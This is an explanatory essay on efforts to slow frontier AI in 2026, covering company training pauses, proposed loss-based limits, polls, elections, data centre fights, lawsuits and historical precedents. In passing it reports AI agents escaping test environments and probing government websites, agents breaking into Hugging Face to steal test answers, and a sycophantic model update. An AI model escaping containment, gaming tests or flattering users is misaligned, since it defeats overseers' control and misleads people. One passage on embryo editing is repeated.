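Sacks was right that no law obliged either company to train its next model. But his test does not distinguish a company that is bluffing from one that sincerely wants to escape the race, since either might keep racing until a rule also bound its rivals. A fairer test is whether the companies took steps that would put them at little disadvantage if their rivals did not join them, such as publishing the limits they would accept if others did too, or supporting a law that would bind them all.

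Some politicians were ready to propose such a law. On 4 August, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, backed the employees and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). On 3 September, nine days before Amodei's essay, the New York Assembly published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), in which the legislators called the recent behaviour of AI agents "a warning shot to us all".

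### Trump's answer, and China's

Trump met the heads of the AI companies at the White House at the end of September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies signed their voluntary accord, and the White House was considering making it binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

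Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October. This came close to refusing the employees' July request for an international effort. But during Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the White House had taken steps towards a hotline on which the two countries could report AI incidents. A hotline could help both governments contain an accident, but it would not limit what either country's companies train.

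Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same "we'd-better-stop moment". The Chinese technology outlet InfoQ covered the American proposals in *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* ("I really hope Google crushes them", 2026), which collects mostly hostile comments from internet users. One commenter thought that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a freeze because they could not face competition from Google, open-source developers or China. These comments are poor evidence of what Chinese officials or developers would accept.

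### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI had already paused some frontier training in August, before Amodei's essay. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links that pause to an unreleased model's escape from its test environment. The company paused training again in late September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped again the previous weekend, even though the company had improved its security after the attack on Hugging Face. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* adds that the agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways.

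Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed the September pause in an essay on 30 November. The pause covered training and evaluation of the company's top models, and they wrote that it came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

OpenAI's management can therefore stop a training run, and will do so even when its rivals continue. But it acted both times because its own agents had escaped, and continuing would have risked another attack, more lawsuits and perhaps government intervention. A company that wanted to go as fast as it safely could might have made the same choice, so the pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI would slow down when nothing had gone wrong.

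### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic slowed down without such an incident. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it would begin in January rather than November, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects.

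Amodei said the purpose of the delay was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights. In its prospectus, it had mentioned a delay of more than a month for security reasons, which may be the same delay. The company also put off some product launches, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026).

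Anthropic would need about nine six-week delays like this one to gain one of the extra years that Amodei wanted, and the world would gain that year only if rivals did the same. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the delay applies to pretraining and not to all of Anthropic's research. If the continuing research produces a better training method before January, the model could make up some of the lost time.

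Anthropic will also wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. This may matter more in the long run than its other measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law imposing similar speed limits on every frontier developer. InfoQ reports that he suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

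Suppose a new model helps build its successor in 150 days, and this work can't start until the wait is over. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by only 9 per cent. If AI later cuts the work to ten days, the same wait more than doubles the cycle, from ten days to 24, and a 60-day wait makes it seven times as long. The rule would therefore slow Anthropic only slightly now and have its largest effect in the runaway case that Amodei fears. Anthropic can also withdraw this promise, as it withdrew its earlier promise to pause.

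Gangwar (2026) asks whether anyone else will delay a model too in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. By early December, there was no public sign that Google or SpaceX had postponed a training run, although Hassabis and Musk had both endorsed the first essay.

Companies continued to release models. Meta introduced Muse Wonder in October, and by the end of November customers could also use Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models. These releases don't show how much difference the delays make, because a model that begins pretraining in January instead of November will reach customers later in 2027. But what the companies considered a slower pace still allowed several new frontier models in one season.

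### What would the companies limit?

An agreement on the pace of AI development needs a way to measure how capable models are. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code.

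The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, meaning that GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next fragment of text was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options.

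Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt the same limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. Because each company would make this promise individually, the plan may carry less risk under competition law than a signed pact, though companies that announce matching limits could still attract a regulator's attention.

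Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, a kind of data companies rarely share. But he pointed out that the two companies' figures are not comparable, because each company tests its models on different code. A loss of 0.76 at one might correspond to 0.85 at the other, and either company could keep its loss above a limit by switching to code that is harder to predict.

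Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A limit on loss would have treated the OpenAI models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 the same, although their capabilities differ. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a score of 149 for o3, which has roughly the same loss.

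Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The warning has some basis, because reinforcement learning teaches models to pursue high scores, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to steal the answers to a test. Companies could also use their time below the cap to look for more efficient ways to train. Lorica would give at least as much attention to how much of the development work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

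The two companies had exchanged data by early December, but Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that they still disagreed about how to measure progress and when to slow down. They also differed on verification. Kaplan wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, while The Rupture Brief found no outside checks in either of OpenAI's November essays. Without such checks, Anthropic would have to trust a score that OpenAI had calculated on its own private code.

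### Why the pace changed so little

Lack of will explains part of this. Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so even the most outspoken chief executive wants something much milder than many of the industry's critics. Pachocki signed the July statement but didn't propose common limits until almost four months later, although nothing prevented OpenAI from publishing a proposal and its loss figures sooner. But OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly have accepted the costs they did if they had no wish to slow down. Anthropic also asked for a law that could block the training of its own models if its safety measures didn't keep up with their abilities.

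Legal risk is a weaker explanation. It may be why the companies exchanged essays instead of signing a pact, but competition law does not stop a company from delaying its own model, giving evaluators access, or saying what it would do if a law bound everyone.

The results fit a collective action problem best, since each chief executive could slightly change the pace of one company but could not set the pace of the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed down on its own when the delay was a matter of weeks, but neither did so for long enough to risk losing its place in the market. Both wanted rules that would also cover their rivals.

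AI companies were already racing each other, and the federal government was best placed to change that, at least within the United States. It had shown in June that it could force a finished model off the market, and Congress could also give it power over training. But Congress passed nothing, and Trump's choice to rely on voluntary promises left the companies in the race.

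## What say does the public have?

Most Americans would probably have liked Trump to do more than collect voluntary promises. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October 2026 poll of American adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In the poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

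Members of the public can affect a model only by reaching someone who can start it, stop it or set conditions on it. They can try to do this by voting, opposing a data centre, suing, giving up a product or joining a consultation.

### What people tell pollsters

In a Wall Street Journal poll, 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that 63 per cent also favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. Because the second figure covers both development and construction, it may include people who only wanted to keep a data centre out of their town.

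Poll results differ considerably. The Center Square, a news service, surveyed 2,585 people on 1–4 June 2026 and found that 45 per cent of registered voters thought there was too little regulation of AI, while 13 per cent thought there was too much. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65 per cent of Americans thought the government had done too little. Part of the gap may come from people without a firm view, since about a fifth of the voters in The Center Square's poll chose none of the three main answers.

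Support remains high when the question is more specific. On 10–11 June the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger rules, asked 1,007 likely voters whether they supported a formal government review process for AI models. The Star-Telegram reports that 64 per cent of Republicans, 76 per cent of Democrats and 63 per cent of independents did. Trump had made such reviews voluntary a week earlier.

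A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid progress, but *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports little agreement among voters on who should regulate it.

People outside the United States are also wary, though less so on average. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in early 2025. In the median country, 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16 per cent were more excited, and 42 per cent felt both equally. In the United States, 50 per cent were more concerned. In a British survey of about 3,500 people by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72 per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

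No developer is publicly known to have delayed a model because of a poll, and public opinion did not persuade the president either. In September, according to Austin, Trump threatened the companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI down. In the October poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how he was handling the issue.

### Votes and campaign money

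Voters could act on these views in the midterm elections of 3 November. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an NBC News exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in choosing a candidate for Congress. This probably overstates how many votes AI changed, because a voter can name several major factors and still vote for their usual party. Ortutay and Sanders also found that few Americans thought either party was better on AI, which makes it hard to vote for slower development by choosing a party. The Daily Yonder, a rural news site, found that local data centres had mixed effects on the vote in rural counties.

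AI companies and their critics both tried to influence congressional races through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. These super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national standard. Its largest donors include investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, as well as OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

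| Race | Spending by AI committees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores; about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, from opponents of strict rules | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer from Public First | Moskowitz won |
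| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint from Leading the Future | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts from Public First | Ricketts won |

Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not clearly a victory for light regulation. In South Carolina, the super PAC money became a liability for Graham because her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". But she might have lost anyway, since she was a Republican in a year when Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

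Election results may be a poor measure of what this money buys. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that the cryptocurrency industry's committees gave small sums to many candidates who were certain to win, partly to reward loyalty and partly to improve their own win rate. She argues that the committees' influence in Congress comes largely from legislators' fear of them. If a legislator drops an AI bill out of fear, there is no vote to count, as Bachrach and Baratz would have predicted. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. It had just over $20 million left after the election, which it could use to threaten opponents in 2028.

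The midterms have not yet changed any decision about a model. From January, though, Democrats will run the committees that can issue subpoenas, so the Commerce Department will find it harder to ignore questions like those the four House members sent Lutnick in June. A new law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

### Refusing a data centre

Voters have been much more successful at stopping data centres locally than at stopping AI models nationally. On the day of the midterms, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and Stanciuc reports that opponents of data centres won 40. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two commissioners who had supported it.

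Trackers disagree about how many projects this opposition has stopped, mainly because they count different things. Relae, a firm that follows such disputes, counted 16 cancellations in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that local governments formally refused seven of the 16, zoning bans stopped four and developers withdrew five. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports at least 75 projects in the first quarter, including delayed ones. The same tracker counted 45 in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*.

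Local moratoria on data centers have so far had little effect on the industry's total computing capacity. In October, the research firm SemiAnalysis checked more than 300 of them and found that they were likely to delay only three projects, with about 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Developers expect to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027. Many moratoria don't cover a project's site, pass after the project has its permit, or expire before construction would begin.

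Developers can also try another town if one refuses. If a company has four possible sites, and each town independently has a 50 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse is only about 6 per cent. A statewide ban covering all four sites would rule them all out at once.

Texas could matter more than all the local bans that SemiAnalysis examined. In September its governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits, a step the audit left out. Gina Hinojosa, who beat him in November, wants a moratorium until the state has passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Stanciuc notes that a 6,400-megawatt site under construction in Texas is meant mostly for Anthropic. A long delay there could limit what Anthropic can train, although nobody has publicly linked a change in a training run to a refused data centre.

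Even then, the voters would not necessarily have been asking for slower AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12 percentage points in 2026, to 61 per cent, while broader views of AI stayed stable. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoria weakens if companies agree to pay the related electricity costs and reduce the environmental damage. A poll by a consulting firm that advises AI companies found slightly more people willing to accept a data centre near home (38 per cent) than opposed to one (34 per cent), though nearly half favoured a temporary construction ban (Axios, 2026). Many residents seem to want better terms, which a company can meet without changing its models.

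### Going to court

Lawsuits have changed how companies treat some users, especially children. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. That October the company said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and other families. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a week after the parents of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, sued it over his death.

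The timing suggests that the lawsuits contributed, but both companies also faced pressure from regulators and legislators. No judge ordered either change.

In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a settlement for downloading pirated books. It had to destroy the pirated files but could keep the models it had already trained. At about $3,000 a book, the settlement gives developers a strong reason to obtain their data lawfully, but no reason to train fewer models.

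State attorneys general can act without waiting for an injured customer to sue. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software to hospitals, over its claims about how rarely its software produced made-up information. The company agreed to explain its accuracy figures properly. The attorneys general of California and Delaware got more from OpenAI because it needed their cooperation to restructure a charity, but most developers aren't charities and don't need that cooperation.

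Courts handle past injuries better than possible future ones. A plaintiff usually has to show who suffered harm and which product caused it, and by then the developer has released the model. Lawsuits can still produce information useful to the public. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee had to testify in Musk's case against Altman, which is how the public knows that the committee twice asked for a delay.

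### Leaving a product

OpenAI has reversed at least two decisions about its models because of user complaints. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days after users complained that the model had become far too flattering. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users missed the old model that OpenAI restored it for paying customers almost at once. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following February, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

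These cases also show why customers can't be relied on to judge whether a model is safe. Before the April update, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway, partly because users in a trial liked it. People may prefer answers that flatter them, and that preference helped bring GPT-4o back in August.

Leaving ChatGPT can also be a political protest. After OpenAI agreed to do classified work for the Pentagon in early 2026, many users deleted the app, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. Within days, OpenAI added language to the contract against domestic surveillance. Some of its employees had also objected, so the change can't be credited to customers alone.

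A company can't tell from a cancelled subscription alone why the customer left, and it may not lose much money. If a million people gave up a $20 monthly plan, the developer would lose $240 million a year, about a third of 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. In September OpenAI had more demand than it could serve, so a new subscriber could have used the computing power that a departing one freed up.

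### When companies ask the public

OpenAI has called for key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes, as Daly notes. Several developers have consulted the public directly, and Anthropic's experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, is the best documented. In 2023 the two organizations invited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants voted on short statements about how it should behave and could add their own. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

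The organisers wanted rules that people with different outlooks could accept. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 70 per cent support in both groups therefore scores higher (0.49) than one with 95 per cent in one group and 50 per cent in the other (0.475), even though the latter has more support overall if the groups are the same size. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, combined similar ones and rewrote the rest as principles for training. About half of the result overlapped with Anthropic's own rules.

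Anthropic trained one small model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The first showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability, and did about as well as the second on language and mathematics. People who compared the two found them similarly helpful and harmless. Anthropic kept its own rules for its commercial model, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3. Staff wrote the 2026 constitution without a comparable exercise.

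| Exercise | Participants | Who set the question | Known effect on a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | The organisers, though participants could add statements | One principle in Claude 3's rules |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams, each testing its own method | OpenAI chose the theme; teams designed the exercises | None publicly known |
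| OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec, 2025 | More than 1,000 people from several countries | OpenAI | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Meta's Community Forum on bullying in virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Meta and its partners | None publicly known |
| Meta's two forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each | Meta and its partners | None publicly known |

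OpenAI chose its ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could have supported. Meta's forums involved more discussion than the others. Participants talked in small groups online before giving their opinions on subjects such as how open a chatbot should be with its users. Landemore regards the forums as proof that large-scale deliberation can work, and wants the companies to help run a worldwide version.

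None of these exercises bound the company that paid for it. The companies also consulted the public late, when they had already decided to build a chatbot, and asked how it should behave. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in a single week how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for, among other things. It could also have asked them whether they wanted a more powerful model, and on what conditions.

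### Have voters already consented?

One could argue that the public has had its say through elected governments. Americans elected Trump, who had promised to regulate AI less, and Californians elected the governor who vetoed SB 1047. Legislators can study a subject for months and weigh it against others, while someone answering a poll can choose caution without giving anything up. In the October poll, most adults also thought economic growth was highly important, and about half said the same of technological innovation. Governments let companies launch most products without a public vote, and voters who dislike the results can elect different representatives.

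This is a reasonable defence of decisions that officials make in the open. Newsom had to explain his veto of SB 1047, voters could judge it, and a later legislature could pass the bill again.

That argument is much less convincing for decisions that never reach an elected body, or that reach one in secret. Austin argues that a few executives and officials are deciding in private meetings how to govern AI, without a decision by legislators or a public vote. The White House's August framework is unpublished, so voters can't tell whether it is too strict or too lax. No American law requires official approval for a training run. Altman recently said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI, and Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

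The main proposals in Congress on frontier models have stalled before a final vote. Defenders of the present arrangement could argue that Congress has consented by leaving the companies alone, but its inaction may reflect deadlock or lobbying as much as approval. A vote rejecting a limit would be better evidence of consent.

About 96 per cent of the world's people live outside the United States and cannot vote in its elections. In Pew's survey, a median of 37 per cent of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively.

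## Have societies ever chosen the course of a technology?

The public has rarely voted on a new technology, but scientists, governments and companies have sometimes restricted one or given it up. Scholars have long disagreed about how much choice these groups had.

### Does technology follow its own course?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) defended a mild version, in which inventions come in a roughly fixed order, with steam mills after hand mills and nuclear power after electricity. He pointed out that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that nobody experimented with electricity in 1500. He thought the order depends on what each age knows and what its industries can make. Hero of Alexandria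 built a steam-powered toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine was not possible until ironworkers could make large, accurate cylinders.

Heilbroner accepted that some societies put far more effort into invention than others, and that designers adapt machines to the workers available. So even if advanced AI had to come after cheap computing, people could still affect when it arrived and who controlled it.

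The sociologists Pinch and Bijker, in *The social construction of facts and artefacts* (1984), argued that a technology's final form looks inevitable only in hindsight. Their main example was the bicycle. Young men in the 1870s liked high-wheeled bicycles because they were fast and daring, while many women and older riders thought them dangerous, so the groups wanted different machines. Dunlop introduced the air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration, but they came to accept the tyre because it was faster.

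Klein and Kleinman explain in *The Social Construction of Technology* that, according to this approach, designers stop changing a machine once the relevant groups accept that it works for them, whether or not it is objectively the best. They also criticize the approach for neglecting social structure. A group with no power may never count as relevant, much as Dahl, in his study of New Haven, missed people who never got a proposal onto the agenda.

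The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electricity networks, thought both sides could be right at different times. People can shape a system fairly easily while it is small. As it grows, more companies, workers and machines depend on it, and it gains what he called momentum. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments, for example, give its suppliers and lenders a reason to want AI to keep growing.

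In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that political arrangements can be built into technology, because some designs settle a dispute in one group's favour. His best-known example was a set of low bridges on Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly chose to keep buses, and therefore poor and Black New Yorkers, away from the beaches. Historians doubt the story, partly because buses were banned from those roads anyway. Winner also thought that a few technologies require a particular kind of politics. Any country with atomic bombs, for example, needs a strict chain of command to control them.

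AI models are probably like the bridges. A company's choice between selling access to a model and publishing its weights can determine who has power over the model, even if the company makes that choice for purely commercial reasons.

### Competition and the limits of choice

Allan Dafoe, who directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind when 80,000 Hours interviewed him in 2025, attributes the fact that people seem free to choose in the short run but not over centuries to military and economic competition. He argues that any group can reject a useful technology, but if a rival adopts it, the group must eventually follow or lose resources to the rival. He compares historians to people studying water, who see the effects of wind and thrown stones when they watch ripples but notice the Moon's effect when they measure sea levels for years.

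Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa rulers, who took power in 1603, put gunsmiths under central control and paid them not to make guns. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within 15 years the old government had fallen, and the new one began to industrialise as fast as it could. This account is slightly oversimplified, since Japanese villagers kept many guns to scare animals off their crops, and a long peace had reduced the demand for weapons. Still, it shows a choice that lasted only until a stronger power threatened Japan.

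Some wider evidence fits Dafoe's theory. Since at least 1850, non-Western countries have generally adopted new weapons much faster than other new technology, according to *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*. Fear of invasion would explain this, although rulers also buy weapons to use against their own people.

If Dafoe is right, restraint on a technology should last where competition is weak or where a rule binds all the competitors.

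### Collingridge's dilemma

Even people who are free to choose a technology's course may not know which course to choose. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, jobs, factories and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Chesterman gives examples of acting too early and too late. The United States fell behind in stem-cell research after restricting it in 2001, and governments did little about social media for two decades.

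Amodei's view that 2023 was too early for a pause reflects the first half of the dilemma. By the time he called for a slower pace in 2026, his company owed payments until 2045.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose all ability to restrain AI. He expects the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models to make restraint harder. Because nobody knows where the point of no return lies, he recommends taking cheap measures now that would let governments act later.

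Suppose early measures cost $20 billion, and there is a 5 per cent chance that governments will need them to prevent $1 trillion of damage. Their expected benefit is $50 billion, even though governments will probably never use them. But governments that act early can regulate the wrong thing. California and the EU both decide which models to regulate mainly by the number of calculations used to train them, and a better algorithm could produce a dangerous model below either threshold.

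Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. That advice counts against publishing the weights of a model whose dangers are still unknown.

### Biologists pause their own research

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They still ruled out the most dangerous experiments.

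Biologists appear to have respected the pause, which lasted about seven months. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar principles into rules for all the researchers it funded. Local committees checked the work, and a scientist who broke the rules could lose grants, as Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, did after he tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without permission. By then NIH was relaxing the rules, because experiments had shown little of the danger people had feared.

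The biologists at Asilomar, which AI researchers often cite as a model, had much less to lose than AI companies do. Hardly anyone was yet selling a product made with recombinant DNA, and a laboratory that paused for several months risked little more than being beaten to publication. NIH could also punish violations by withholding funding. No government agency pays for OpenAI's or Anthropic's training runs, so none can punish them that way.

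The organisers also kept biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then building a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering, and nothing the scientists agreed at Asilomar could have stopped it.

### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had about nine. Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, with no veto to protect violators from punishment. The Americans would give up their bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

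*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews what scholars have learned from this, including that rivals are unlikely to think a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. Amodei's proposal could meet the same objection in Beijing, since it is meant to stop Chinese developers from overtaking American ones. The review also finds that a new technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, though most still fail.

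The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, while the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, those members got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The treaty left the details of these inspections to agreements between the agency and each country (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

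In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries also relied on American or Soviet protection and had no great need for a bomb. The treaty also has serious gaps. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in 1991. Even so, members made the treaty permanent in 1995, and no other limit on a military technology has bound so many countries for so long.

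A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and which inspectors can measure. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent for AI, and only a few companies make them. But a chip that trains a frontier model can also run a bank's customer service, and a thief can copy a finished model in hours. The countries that signed the treaty gave up a weapon and kept the profitable civilian technology, whereas in AI the dangerous product and the profitable one are often the same model.

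### The ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in most refrigerators and many spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to cut CFC production by half. They later agreed to a near-total ban, which took effect in 1996 for rich countries and in 2010 for poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

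*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this success to scientific consensus, alternative technologies and financial help for developing countries. The consensus was still incomplete when governments signed the treaty, because scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The economics were unusually favourable. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation for years, but CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell the replacements. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, which gave them an economic reason to join.

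Governments report their own production of ozone-depleting gases, and scientists can check the total by sampling the air. In 2018, scientists found that somebody was making a banned gas, CFC-11, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell within about two years.

Outsiders have no comparable way to detect an AI training run. Satellites can photograph a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. The lack of a substitute is probably a bigger obstacle. A refrigerator works about as well with a different gas, but a developer that gives up a more capable model has nothing equally valuable to sell.

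### Edited embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass the change on to their own children. Chinese guidelines already prohibited making such changes, and the organisers of an international summit in 2015 had said it would be irresponsible to do so until scientists understood the risks and society broadly agreed. Several foreign scientists had known or suspected what he was planning, but the public first learned of it from a journalist.

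In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A third child he had edited was born in 2019. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison that year, and China made the practice a specific crime in 2021. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited editing embryos to produce babies and none explicitly allowed it. No other scientist is known to have produced an edited baby in the six years after the 2018 announcement.

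So the restraint held after it was breached, even though monitoring was poor and one small team could break the rules. Few people had a strong reason to copy him, because parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead. That may change. In 2025 an American company called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

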